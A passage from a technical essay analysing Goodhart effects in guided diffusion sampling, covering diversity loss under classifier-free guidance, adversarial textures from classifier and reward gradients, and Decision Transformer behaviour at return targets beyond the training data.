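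In high dimensions this happens while a lot of noise remains, so the rest of the sampling process is effectively unguided and long enough to correct the early push. As the dimension d goes to infinity, the samples follow the class's true distribution at any guidance scale w. When d is finite, the samples' average overshoots the class average by a relative amount of order 1/√d, and their variance is somewhat too small. In simulations at w = 16, both errors were clear in two dimensions and practically absent in 200.

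The result does not settle the matter for images, even though they have many thousands of dimensions, because it requires well-separated classes and many conditions overlap. In the earlier example, the condition only favours some values of the feature x over others, so x never settles into a distinct class and guidance keeps narrowing its distribution until the end. The result also requires an exact unconditional model, which would denoise a half-finished picture of a spaniel as a spaniel. A less accurate model would keep pulling the picture towards a generic image, and guidance would keep pushing it away from that image.

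Pavasovic and colleagues found that in four image models, the difference between the two score functions rises and then falls during sampling, as their theory predicts. But they rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, so the curves do not show whether the remaining difference is small enough to ignore. Backour and colleagues found that recall on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was highest at w = 1, the lowest scale they tried, which suggests that high dimension does not fully protect real models from losing diversity.

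### Guidance at some noise levels only

If guidance reduces diversity mainly in the early steps, omitting it there should restore diversity. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) found in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* that guidance is harmful at high noise levels, useful at intermediate ones and largely unnecessary at low ones. Restricting guidance to the intermediate levels, a method called interval guidance, improved the best FID on ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels from 1.81 to 1.40.

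FID mixes quality with diversity, so recall is a better test of diversity. Backour and colleagues measured recall for several schedules on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The table also shows the schedules' chess-style ratings, calculated from votes in their blind poll.

| Schedule | Average w | Recall (Inception) | FID | Voters' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.14 | 0.454 | 20.15 | 1048 |
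| Interval | 4.02 | 0.506 | 15.80 | 992 |
| Rising, then falling | 4.82 | 0.453 | 19.88 | 1054 |
| Rising throughout | 3.28 | 0.541 | 13.91 | 959 |

The interval schedule has nearly the same average scale as the constant one but clearly higher recall, which suggests that the timing of guidance matters as well as the amount. The schedule that rises throughout has the highest recall, although its guidance is strongest at the end. This also suggests that early guidance is the main cause of missing modes, but the schedule's lower average scale may account for part of the gain. The schedule that rises and then falls, which Jin and colleagues designed to preserve diversity, has no better recall than constant guidance.

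Other tests of interval guidance also gave mixed results. Pavasovic and colleagues found that it raised recall by 0.005 to 0.027 on four models and lowered recall on a fifth. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) reports that it raised the Vendi score on a pretrained text-to-image model only from 2.35 to 2.49.

Some of the loss comes from numerical error. At w = 9, Jin and colleagues measured a diversity of 0.87 for ordinary CFG with 5 network evaluations and 1.20 with 20. Interval guidance scored 1.14 with 5 evaluations and 1.20 with 20, so its large advantage disappeared with more evaluations. Strong early guidance therefore reduces diversity much more when the sampling steps are coarse.

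Modes missing from strongly guided samples also seem to remain reachable. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports that recall and the Vendi score fell on Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the guidance scale w rose from 3.5 to 7.5. With guidance unchanged, choosing the starting noise differently raised diversity at every scale in that range. This fits Jin and colleagues' theorem that small clusters keep their own region at any guidance scale.

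It is less clear whether pressure towards the condition causes the loss. Interval guidance turns CFG off at high noise levels, where the condition has the most influence, which supports a link to the proxy. But Berrada Ifriqi, Romero-Soriano and colleagues (*Entropy Rectifying Guidance for Diffusion and Flow Models*, 2025) measured a recall of 34.6% for autoguidance and 44.0% for CFG on a text-to-image model. If amplifying the condition were the only cause, autoguidance should have preserved diversity better. They chose each method's settings for the best overall ranking, so the two guidance strengths were not matched.

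Their method replaces the unconditional prediction with a weakened conditional one. Combined with APG, it achieved a recall of 50.3% and also beat CFG on precision and prompt matching. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a method that had the highest class accuracy and recall of the three it compared on CIFAR-10. Neither comparison includes the same model without guidance, so they show only that some methods lose less diversity than others for the same or better quality.

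A high diversity score can also mean that the model has stopped following the prompt. In tests in *Don't Settle at the Mode!*, CADS, which adds noise to the condition during sampling, raised the Vendi score from 2.35 to 7.05, but the CLIP measure of prompt matching fell from 33.7 to 17.6. With the settings that Berrada Ifriqi and colleagues chose, CADS raised recall slightly without weakening prompt matching.

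### A proxy that leaves variety out

For an illustrator who wants one good picture of a dog, losing diversity is not a Goodhart effect, because the missing pictures were never part of the goal. Voters in the poll, for example, judged images individually, and their ratings put the four schedules in the reverse order of recall, although the differences in rating between neighbouring schedules are within the margin of error. Losing diversity does more harm to an illustrator who wants several drafts to choose from.

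Loss of diversity is a failure for a researcher who wants a faithful set. The proxy rates each image separately, so its average over a set is highest when every image is a copy of the highest-rated one. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, prove this for fine-tuning, which trains a model to produce images with higher ratings. If nothing constrains the model, the average reward is highest when all the probability is on the top-rated image, or on any mixture of images tied for the top rating. They count this collapse as reward hacking and argue that it comes from maximizing the average reward rather than from flaws in the reward. Correcting the reward would change which image remains, but the others would still disappear. Guidance approaches the same result in the bell-curve example, where the variance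 shrinks to zero as w grows.

None of the four Goodhart types describes loss of diversity well. The bell-curve example has no noise, so the loss is not regressional, and no second agent, so it is not adversarial. The loss is also not causal, because drawing from the tilted distribution by selection alone would give the same narrow result.

Extremal Goodhart is a closer match. Judging a set of images by their average fit to the condition oversimplifies what makes a set good, because it ignores variety. In Manheim and Garrabrant's formula for model insufficiency, variety would be part of the error term, G′. At low guidance scales the omission hardly matters, because better images make up for the lost variety, but at high scales the loss of variety dominates. This would explain why FID improves and then worsens as the scale rises.

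This reading is hard to support because the loss begins before the extremes. In the bell-curve example, going from w = 1 to w = 2 removes a third of the variance, while going from w = 8 to w = 9 removes only a tenth. The narrowing also occurs with purely Gaussian data, where extremal effects should disappear according to Garrabrant's test.

More accurately, the proxy leaves out one cause of a set's value. A set of images is valuable partly because the images are good and partly because they differ, and guidance improves their quality but reduces their diversity. This doesn't make the loss causal Goodhart, since selection also reduces diversity. The loss is best classed as the result of an incomplete proxy, which falls outside the four types.

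If this diagnosis is right, making variety part of what guidance optimizes should restore it. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) tried this by guiding a diffusion model towards a higher Vendi score. Recall and the related measure coverage improved along with the Vendi score. Guidance did not target these two measures, so their improvement suggests that the added variety was genuine.

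The incomplete proxy explains only the narrowing that exact tilting would produce. When the sampler narrows the output further, as in the bell-curve example, the extra narrowing is a side effect of the guidance formula, as is the drift to the edge of the data. Coarse steps add numerical error. With a crude unconditional model, CFG's ratio combines evidence that a picture shows a dog with a bonus for showing a common sort of dog. Strong guidance selects for both, which is closer to regressional Goodhart.

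## Adversarial textures from classifier and reward gradients

Guidance can reduce diversity even if the proxy rates every picture correctly. In classifier guidance and reward guidance, the network that supplies the rating can also rate individual pictures incorrectly. Its gradient may then add faint, noise-like textures that raise the rating without making the picture look more like what the user asked for.

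### How noise can raise a classifier's confidence

A colour picture of 128 × 128 pixels consists of 49,152 brightness values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose that a classifier gives the picture a 1% probability of showing a dog. Suppose also that the log-odds of "dog", the logarithm of p/(1 − p), have a slope of 0.01 with respect to every value, upwards for some and downwards for others. If a program moves each value by 0.01 in the direction that favours "dog", the log-odds rise by

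49,152 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 4.9

and the probability jumps to 58%. A person would barely see the change. A random pattern of the same strength would typically shift the log-odds by only about 0.02, because most of its effects would cancel.

Adversarial attacks use the gradient because it gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the score. Classifier guidance uses the same gradient to steer sampling. Part of the gradient may darken the pixels where a nose should be, and part may be a meaningless pattern like the one above, but guidance multiplies both by the scale w.

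Photographs almost never contain such patterns, so training reveals little about how the classifier responds to them. Skycak's *Intuiting Adversarial Examples in Neural Networks via a Simple Computational Experiment* compares training to a series of exams in one narrow subject, which leave a student unprepared for anything outside it.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show how loosely training constrains a classifier's gradients. A classifier first computes a number for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits f into probabilities:

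p(c | x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σ exp(f_j(x))

where the sum runs over all the classes. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because g cancels. The classifier's accuracy stays the same, and so does its loss, the negative log-probability of the correct class. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything at all.

*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) cites this result as a reason to distrust classifier guidance. But the result doesn't quite apply, because guidance follows the gradient of log p(c | x), and g cancels there too.

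Srinivas and Fleuret also observe that a classifier can have an excellent loss and useless gradients. Adding a tiny ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss changes it by at most ε, but can change its slope with respect to a pixel by up to mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the slope can change by as much as 10. Srinivas and Fleuret add that the gradient of the loss is close to zero when the classifier is already confident, so small errors can dominate it. Strong guidance produces this situation, since it drives the classifier's confidence towards 100% and keeps multiplying what remains of the gradient.

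This argument shows only that training permits bad gradients. Whether they harm guided pictures is a question for experiment.

### A classifier trained to resist attacks

Kawar and colleagues tested this by changing the classifier and keeping the diffusion model. They trained a new classifier to correctly label noisy images that an attack had altered. The attack took up to seven small steps along the classifier's gradient, within a fixed limit on the total change, and stopped as soon as the classifier mislabeled the image. This training penalizes ripples in the loss, because the attack exploits them.

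Classifiers trained this way, known as robust classifiers, tend to have perceptually aligned gradients. This means that changing an image to raise the classifier's probability for a class gives the image features that people associate with that class (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2023, *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*). With an ordinary classifier, the same procedure mostly adds noise.

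Kawar and colleagues generated 50,000 ImageNet images at 128 × 128 pixels with each method. The diffusion model already took the class as an input, so w = 1 means no extra guidance.

| Guidance | Scale (w) | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier | 1.5 | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier | 2 | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

The robust classifier had lower recall because the two classifiers ran at different scales, each at the one that gave its best results. When both ran at w = 2, the robust classifier had higher precision (0.82 against 0.80) and higher recall (0.56 against 0.53). Its advantage in precision grew from zero at w = 1.5 to 0.03 at w = 5. A growing gap would be expected if stronger guidance exploits the ordinary classifier's faults more, but differences this small are weak evidence.

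FID, precision and recall all rely on image-recognition networks, which may share the classifier's weaknesses, so Kawar and colleagues also asked people to compare 200 pairs of pictures. Each pair was made from the same class and random seed. Of the 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier's picture, 32.4% favoured the ordinary classifier's, and the rest expressed no preference. Excluding answers with no preference, a majority favoured the robust classifier's picture in 61.5% of the pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5%. But the survey used the same unequal guidance scales as the table, so these preferences may partly reflect stronger guidance.

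In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) also found that adversarial training matters on a related task. They worked with flow-matching models, which are related to diffusion models and turn noise into images along smooth paths. They trained a classifier to distinguish partly generated samples from points on paths that end at real images, then used its gradient to correct the samples. On CIFAR-10, this reduced FID from 4.34 to 3.47. Without adversarial training, the gradients became unstable and further corrections helped only erratically. A corrector that learned a score function did slightly better than the adversarially trained classifier, with an FID of 3.37.

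### Classifiers that have never seen noise

The ordinary classifier in Kawar and colleagues' comparison was trained on noisy images, which may be why replacing it made only a modest difference. Many newer methods use training-free guidance, which applies a network trained only on clean images to the denoised prediction, so it doesn't require training a special classifier.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to guide a diffusion model towards the ImageNet class "indigo bird". The classifier's loss fell to a low level both in a run that produced the bird and in one that did not. The researchers also proved that, under certain smoothness assumptions, each guidance step reduces the loss once the noise is light. This guarantees progress on the proxy, but not that the image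 will show the intended class.

Their explanation is that noise smooths a classifier. Suppose that a loss never exceeds C, however jagged it may be. Average it over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ around each image, and the slope of the averaged loss can never be steeper than

C √(2 / (πσ²)) ≈ 0.8 C/σ

Such a limit on the slope is called a Lipschitz bound. It holds because averaging cancels fine detail. Averaging multiplies a ripple sin(mx) by exp(−m²σ²/2), so with m = 100 and σ = 0.05 the ripple becomes about 270,000 times smaller. A broad change, such as adding or removing a beak in a picture, survives the averaging.

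The bound loosens as the noise decreases. If C is 10, the steepest possible slope is about 8 at σ = 1 and about 800 at σ = 0.01. A classifier trained on noisy images therefore has the least protection near the end of sampling, when fine texture forms. The bound also applies to the averaged loss, which a trained network only approximates, so the network could still contain small ripples.

Shen and colleagues showed the difference by following each classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps from a random background, without a diffusion model. The classifier trained on noisy images produced patterns resembling a cockerel and a goldfinch, while the pattern from ResNet-50 resembled neither.

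Averaging a clean-image classifier over noise during sampling would require an impractically large number of noisy copies. Shen and colleagues instead average the gradient over a small set of altered copies of the denoised prediction. They shift, resize or recolour each copy, or cut pieces out of it. A texture that works only at exact pixel positions tends to lose its effect when the picture moves, while a real feature such as a beak stays recognisable. With ten alterations, the ResNet-50 gradient began to show the colour and shape of the target.

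To test whole pictures, they guided an ImageNet model with one version of CLIP, the prompt-matching network, and scored the results with a larger version to avoid rewarding adversarial images. Their method scored 27.7, compared with 25.9 for FreeDoM, the method they built on. This supports the remedy, but their method also changed the size of the guidance steps, so averaging may not explain the whole improvement. The two versions of CLIP may also share weaknesses.

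In their experiments on human motion, by contrast, Shen and colleagues used a simple formula for a figure's distance from a target and from obstacles as the loss. They left out the averaging because they saw no obvious adversarial gradients. Such a formula has no learned responses to unfamiliar patterns, although a user may still have chosen the wrong formula.

### Reward models and second scorers

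Reward guidance usually works like training-free guidance, with a reward model in place of the classifier. Its strength is λ, the number that multiplies the rating's gradient in formulas such as the one in *RadAG* (2026).

*Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that steering samples with the gradient of a rating is susceptible to reward hacking, in which the rating rises without the improvement the user wanted. The rating must have a gradient, so in practice it comes from a neural network. Other samplers avoid the gradient by developing several samples in parallel and repeatedly replacing those with low ratings with copies of those with high ones. This is closer to selection than to steering, so it should rarely produce textures the unguided model would almost never make.

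*VaLoP* (Kim, 2026) guides both image generators and robot policies, and reports higher target rewards than earlier gradient methods achieve. This is evidence of more effective optimization, but a second scorer is needed to show that the images are also better.

Some papers on reward training, which changes the generator's parameters instead of its sampling steps, run such checks. *GARDO* (2025) trains on one set of ratings and looks for reward hacking with five others, including ImageReward, a model of human preferences. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) trains every method until its aesthetic rating approaches 6.0, then compares the methods on the remaining measures. The paper's own method came first or second on all of them. As training continued, that method's other ratings held up until its aesthetic rating reached 7, then worsened slightly, which the paper attributes to over-optimization.

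Matching methods on the target rating makes the comparison fair, because any remaining difference must come from how each method reached that rating. The same design would suit sampling-time guidance. A researcher could raise λ for each method until all reached the same rating, then evaluate the pictures with a second scorer and human judges.

Some of what researchers call reward hacking needs no faulty scorer at all. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, study data that follow a bell curve and a reward that is highest at a point a:

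r(x) = −(x − a)²

The correct push again depends on an average over all the possible clean images, this time of exp(λr), but practical methods often estimate that average from a single image. For data with mean 0 and variance 1, with a = 3 and λ = 1, Dandapanthula and Boffi's formulas give a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.33 under correct guidance. The one-image estimate gives a mean of about 3.2 and a variance of 0.14, so the average sample has moved past a, where the reward is highest. This overshoot is a side effect of the formula, like the drift to the edge of the data, and doesn't come from an error in the scorer. Averaging over more images improves the estimate only slowly, so Dandapanthula and Boffi instead reduce λ while the clean image is still uncertain.

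They also guided FLUX.1, a text-to-image model, towards blue pictures, rating each picture by its average blue value minus its average red and green values. Ordinary guidance produced flat blue pictures in which an artist or the artist's candles had disappeared. The rating measured blueness accurately but ignored the artist, whom the user also wanted. An incomplete proxy therefore made the loss possible, as it does with loss of diversity. When λ was reduced early on, the pictures were still very blue and kept the artist and the candlelight, so excessive steering had also contributed.

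Ordinary guidance with ImageReward as the scorer produced an unnatural picture of an archaeologist without the brush specified in the prompt. Adversarial errors in ImageReward, an incomplete proxy or an overshooting sampler could each have caused this, and one picture isn't enough to tell which. Scoring the picture with a second preference model would help to identify adversarial errors.

### Why classifier-free guidance is less exposed

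CFG follows the difference between two denoised predictions, so there is no separate classifier to exploit. Training also constrains the direction of guidance much more tightly than in classifier guidance. A diffusion model is trained directly on the denoised predictions that determine this direction, while a classifier is trained only on its output, not on the gradient used for guidance.

Suppose that an error like the earlier ripple changes the score function by 10 at some pixel. The denoised prediction changes by σ² times as much. At σ = 0.5, that is 2.5, which is more than the whole range of brightness. Training would penalize this heavily, whereas in a classifier the same change of slope could raise the loss by only 0.001. At σ = 0.01, the prediction would change by just 0.001, which would barely affect the training loss, but the error would also have little effect on the picture unless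 w was very large.

Two experiments with classifiers support this explanation indirectly. Ganz and colleagues trained classifiers to align their gradients with those of diffusion models. The classifiers became more resistant to attack, although their training included no attacked images, which suggests that a diffusion model's gradients follow meaningful features. Srinivas and Fleuret added a form of score matching, the principle behind diffusion training, to the training of a CIFAR-100 classifier. They then generated images by following the gradients of its logits. An independent classifier recognized the intended class in 73% of these images, compared with 59% for an ordinary classifier. Penalizing large gradients instead raised this to 80%, so smoothness may matter more than score matching itself, although none of the images looked realistic.

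CFG can also fail, because its two predictions are trained on noisy versions of real images and strong guidance can take samples elsewhere. Training also doesn't directly measure the error in the difference between the predictions. Where the true difference is nearly zero, most of the predicted difference may be error, which guidance multiplies. Such errors can distort a picture, but there is no particular reason to expect them to raise an outside classifier's confidence. A direct test would be to guide the same diffusion model with CFG and with a classifier, match the two sets of pictures on that classifier's confidence, and compare them using several independent classifiers.

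### An attack without an attacker

On a strict reading, adversarial textures are not adversarial Goodhart, because Manheim and Garrabrant require a second agent and a sampler isn't one. Gao and colleagues define the type more loosely, as cases where the model being optimized actively manipulates the proxy, but a sampler that applies a fixed formula has no strategy for doing so.

Extremal Goodhart fits better, in the form of model insufficiency. The classifier learned a link between pixels and classes that works on photographs, but guidance produces patterns that photographs don't contain. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, one cause of model insufficiency is too few observations, and adversarial training supplies the missing ones. Kawar and colleagues switched to an adversarially trained classifier, kept the diffusion model and guidance method the same, and obtained somewhat better pictures.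 This suggests that the original classifier's errors caused at least part of the damage.

A picture can be extreme even when it looks almost identical to an ordinary one, because distance in pixels is a poor guide to how unusual a pattern is. The pattern in the dog example shifted the log-odds by 4.9, while random patterns of the same strength typically shift them by 0.02. Its effect is therefore more than 200 standard deviations from the average for random patterns. Demski and Garrabrant describe extremal Goodhart as the result of optimizing so hard that outputs stop being typical, and in this sense the picture is very far from typical.

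Causal Goodhart describes how the sampler arrives at an adversarial texture. The pixels that raise the rating are not the ones that make the object, so guidance can change them without affecting the object. This resembles the cobra effect, which Manheim and Garrabrant count as a form of metric manipulation. A texture that hardly ever varies in photographs is an overlooked cause of the rating, like the pupils' past papers, except that here the user's own program exploits it. The match is a little loose because guidance changes the rating by changing the picture, whereas a teacher might alter a mark directly in the register.

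Selecting among unguided samples would almost certainly avoid these textures, but that result wouldn't distinguish the causal explanation from the extremal one. The causal explanation predicts it, and so does the extremal one, because no practical number of samples would include a pattern 200 standard deviations from the average. Both explanations can be true, since the scorer is wrong about certain patterns and steering produces them.

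The word "adversarial" is still defensible because the sampler searches for whatever raises the rating, using the same gradient an attacker would. If an engineer repairs one weakness, the new classifier's gradient points towards any that remain. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is therefore a poor guide to how safe a classifier is to optimize, as it is to how well the classifier would withstand an attack. Mind (2017), in a comment on the conditions for Goodhart's curse, notes that an AI that maximizes a neural network's estimate of some desirable feature faces the standard problem of adversarial examples.

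The dispute matters because, if adversaries alone could find inputs that fool a network badly, ordinary optimization of a learned goal might be safe. The blog post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives the usual account of adversarial examples, in which an adversary uses gradient-based optimization to find images that a trained network gets wrong. Shen and colleagues' experiment with ResNet-50 suggests that optimization is enough without an adversary. They were trying to draw a goldfinch, but following the gradient produced a pattern that didn't resemble one.

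The search can therefore fairly be called "adversarial", but the Goodhart type is extremal, with a causal route. This distinction affects which remedies will last. When a user lowers w, the textures fade and the sampler does nothing to compensate, whereas a person who profits from high ratings would have a reason to look for another way to get them.

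## Return targets beyond the training data

A return-conditioned planner can fail even at w = 1 if the user asks for a higher return than any in its training data.

### Counting down from the target

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known planner of this kind, also called Decision Transformer. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it learns from logged runs. For each step of a run, the program calculates the return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. The network learns to predict the logged action from the recent states, actions and returns-to-go.

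When the planner controls a robot, the future rewards are unknown, so the user's target takes their place:

1. The user sets a return target, say 3,000.
2. The network reads the current state and the remaining target, and outputs an action.
3. The robot takes the action and earns a reward, say 3.
4. The program subtracts the reward from the target, leaving 2,997, and goes back to step 2.

The remaining target is close to zero at the end of a run if the original target was realistic, but drifts further from anything in the data if it was not. Suppose runs last 1,000 steps, no logged robot earned more than 3 per step, and the user asks for a total of 5,000. Even a robot that earns 3 at every step has 3,500 to go at the halfway point, where no logged run had more than 1,500 left. RvS (reinforcement learning via supervised learning), a simpler planner without a transformer, divides the remaining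 target by the number of steps left and uses the result as its input. For the same robot, this input rises from 5 per step at the start to 7 at the halfway point and 23 with 100 steps left.

Ajay and colleagues hold the Decision Diffuser's return target at 1 for the whole run and choose a guidance scale between 1.2 and 1.8 for each task.

### Two ways of asking for more

Raising the guidance scale amplifies a condition that the network saw in training, so the effect is easier to predict than that of an unfamiliar target. Suppose a planner predicts a running speed of 2 metres per second with no return target and 3 with a target of 1, the highest in its training data. Training covered both conditions, and at w = 2, CFG extrapolates from the two predictions to 4. If the user instead keeps w = 1 and raises the target to 1.5, the network might predict 4, but it might equally stay at 3 or drop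 to 1.

Some planners have a target or a guidance scale, but not both. The Decision Transformer and RvS have only a target. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) describes a method with only a guidance scale, in which CFG controls how far a robot's behaviour departs from the logged behaviour, without an explicit estimate of return.

No published experiment seems to measure how the achieved return varies with both the guidance scale w and the return target. *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* comes closest, since it tried a range of values for each. A clean test would raise w with the target fixed at 1, then raise the target with w fixed at 1, and record both the reward and how far the planned states stray from logged ones. Current evidence about extreme targets comes mainly from planners without a guidance scale.

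### What happens as the target rises

Chen and colleagues ran the Decision Transformer with a wide range of target returns on Atari video games and simulated robots. The achieved return was highly correlated with the target on every task, and matched it almost perfectly on Pong and on two of the robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. They report that on a few games, such as Seaquest, the model could exceed the best return in its training data.

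These successes were modest in absolute terms. For their main results on Seaquest and another game, Qbert, Chen and colleagues set the target to about five times the highest return in the data. On a scale where a professional player scores 100, the Decision Transformer scored 2.5 on Seaquest, and the same network trained without targets scored 2.1. On Qbert, the scores were 15.4 with the target and 17.3 without one. On HalfCheetah, where the data contained relatively low returns, they found that a target of half the expert's return worked better than the full return.

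Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found much sharper failures. They set the target to an expert's return on three simulated robots from D4RL, a standard collection of logged runs. D4RL scores are about 0 for random actions and 100 for an expert. On HalfCheetah's "medium-replay" data, which record a robot's progress from beginner to mediocre, RvS scored −0.4 and the Decision Transformer scored 34.5. On the "medium" data, which come from a single mediocre robot, RvS scored 16.2 and the Decision Transformer scored 42.5. Earlier work had reported better results for RvS, but had tuned the target for each task by trying the planner out, which isn't possible when an engineer has only the logged runs.

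An expert target was not always harmful. With medium-replay data for Hopper, a one-legged robot, RvS scored 87.7 and the Decision Transformer 56.4.

Later studies also cast doubt on how closely the Decision Transformer follows its target. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested several variants and found a large gap between target and achieved return. On HalfCheetah, changing the target had almost no effect. These results seem to contradict the near-perfect match that Chen and colleagues reported.

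The choice of data may explain the disagreement. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) measured the average gap between target and achieved return for seven evenly spaced targets, all within the range of the data. They scaled returns so that the lowest target was 0 and the highest was 100. On HalfCheetah, the gap was 7.2 with medium-replay data, which Chen and colleagues used, but 36.9 with medium data. A planner that ignored the target and always achieved 50 would have a smaller average gap, 28.6. Planners probably learn less about targets from the medium data because those runs come from a single robot and tend to earn similar returns.

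### Poor data and inflexible networks

Nguyen and colleagues separated two causes of the collapse. To test the effect of the data, they trained RvS on three sets of runs by Walker2d, a two-legged robot. RvS stayed reliable for targets above the best logged return when it was trained on medium data or a mixture of medium and expert data. When it was trained on medium-replay data, in which most runs earned little, its performance dropped quickly once the target passed a certain point.

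The Decision Transformer was reliable on all three sets, so architecture matters too. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that it was reliable because it receives the state and the target as separate tokens. Its attention layers, which decide how much each token contributes, can then give an unfamiliar target almost no weight. RvS combines the two in a single input and can't ignore the target as easily. They tested this explanation by joining each state and target into one token in the Decision Transformer, changing nothing else. Performance then depended strongly on the target and fell quickly once the target left the range of the data.

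The Decision Transformer's stability therefore seems to come partly from being insensitive to the requested return. Tanaka and colleagues found direct signs of this on a four-legged robot, Ant. The network gave most of its attention to states and little to returns-to-go, and it kept earning rewards long after it had met a low target. They redesigned the network so that returns-to-go always influence the action, which reduced the average gap between target and actual return on Ant's medium-replay data from 23.2 to 3.5. Their targets ranged from the bottom 5% to the top 5% of the data, so the test doesn't show whether the redesigned network also handles targets beyond that range.

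### Why training leaves the response open

RvS learns by minimising the average of

(a − π(s, g))²

over the logged runs, where s is a state, g is the return-to-go (per remaining step), a is the logged action and π(s, g) is the network's prediction. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) uses separate symbols for the return stored in the data and the target requested at run time, and only the stored return appears in the loss. Two networks that agree on every logged return therefore have the same loss, even if one runs faster when the target rises further and the other falls over. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accordingly describes a target far above the data as an "extrapolation request" that the training objective does not constrain.

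A network's response to a return target beyond the training data depends on the network's structure and on chance details of training. RvS, for example, uses a network whose output is made up of straight-line pieces. As the target rises, the output eventually follows a single straight line, which may keep increasing the force requested from a motor long after this stops being useful.

Even a good network may lack the information it needs. Suppose a robot first goes left or right, arrives at the same junction either way, and then goes up or down. Going right and going up each earn 1, and the other moves earn nothing. The data contain two runs, left–up and right–down, each with a return of 1. The best route, right–up, would earn 2, but it isn't in the data.

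If the user asks for a return of 2, the training data don't determine the network's first action. In those data, a target of 1 at the start is followed once by left and once by right, and a target of 2 never appears. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, assume that a Decision Transformer in this position mixes the actions from the logged runs, so it sometimes goes left and can no longer reach a return of 2. Under that assumption, they prove that in some cases like this every Decision Transformer falls short of the best return, even though the environment is deterministic and the data include every action in every state.

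Zhou and colleagues need no such assumption for a planner that sees only the current state and remaining target. If the example is changed so that left earns 1 and right earns nothing, and the logged runs are left–down and right–up, the training set still has the same four examples: left and right at the start with a return-to-go of 1, up at the junction with 1, and down at the junction with 0. But the robot should now start by going left. The planner cannot learn from these examples which of the two environments it is in. Zhou and colleagues use a pair of environments like this to prove that any such planner must fail in at least one of them.

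They also studied the problem in a simulated maze. One kind of logged run reached the goal by a detour, and another covered only the start of a shorter route. The best logged return was 71.8, and the Decision Transformer averaged 57.2. Their method learned a model of the maze, used it to simulate new runs, and trained a planner only on those whose predicted return exceeded the best logged return. This planner averaged 91.5. An ambitious target worked better once the training set contained simulated examples of it.

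A planner can sometimes combine logged runs without this step. Ajay and colleagues trained the Decision Diffuser on 500 runs from point A to point B and 500 from B to C, and it produced nearly straight paths from A to C. The argument about isolated examples doesn't apply to it because it learns sequences of states, which show how one part of a run leads to the next.

### Making high targets safer

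Nguyen and colleagues proposed a remedy for each of the two causes they found. The first, trajectory weighting, makes training use high-return runs more often. They sort the runs into 20 groups by return and sample each group with a probability proportional to

f / (f + λ) × exp(−(r_max − r) / κ)

where f is the group's share of the runs, r is its average return and r_max is the best return in the data. They set λ to 0.01 and κ to the difference between r_max and the 90th percentile. Suppose that the best return is 100 and the 90th percentile is 60, so κ is 40. A group with an average return of 98 and only 1% of the runs then has a weight of 0.48. A group with an average of 20 and 30% of the runs has a weight of 0.13. Training samples the rare group more than three times as often as the common one, without discarding the weaker runs.

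The second remedy, a conservative regularizer, trains the network on examples of extreme targets. It takes runs from the top 5% and raises their returns-to-go by a random amount, so that each total is at least as high as the best return in the data. It then penalizes the network for departing from the actions in those runs. The network thus learns to imitate the best runs when the user asks for a higher return than any in the data.

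The table shows how each remedy affected RvS. Robot scores use the D4RL scale, and Qbert scores are scaled so that a professional player scores 100. AntMaze scores are the percentage of attempts in which a robot reached its goal, averaged over six datasets.

| Task | RvS | With weighting | With regularizer | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 54.0 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 72.8 |
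| Hopper, medium-replay | 87.7 | 92.4 | 91.5 | 87.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 16.2 | 4.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 |
| Qbert | −0.4 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 19.1 |
| AntMaze | 18.3 | 29.2 | 18.2 | 29.5 |

On HalfCheetah and Qbert, where RvS did badly, the regularizer provided most of the improvement, and weighting alone did little or made results worse. AntMaze serves as a control because its return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so there is no reason to set a target above 1. There the regularizer had no effect, and weighting produced all of the gain. Across the nine robot datasets, the two remedies together raised RvS's average score from 64.6 to 76.5. The Decision Transformer already handled high targets, and weighting alone raised its average from 66.7 to 71.9.

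A simpler precaution is to cap the target at the best return in the data. Nguyen and colleagues found that no single cap suited every dataset. With Walker2d's medium data, for example, RvS did best at 0.8 times the maximum. They also object that a cap rules out any improvement on the data. Their regularized planner, by contrast, exceeded the best logged returns on Qbert and Seaquest.

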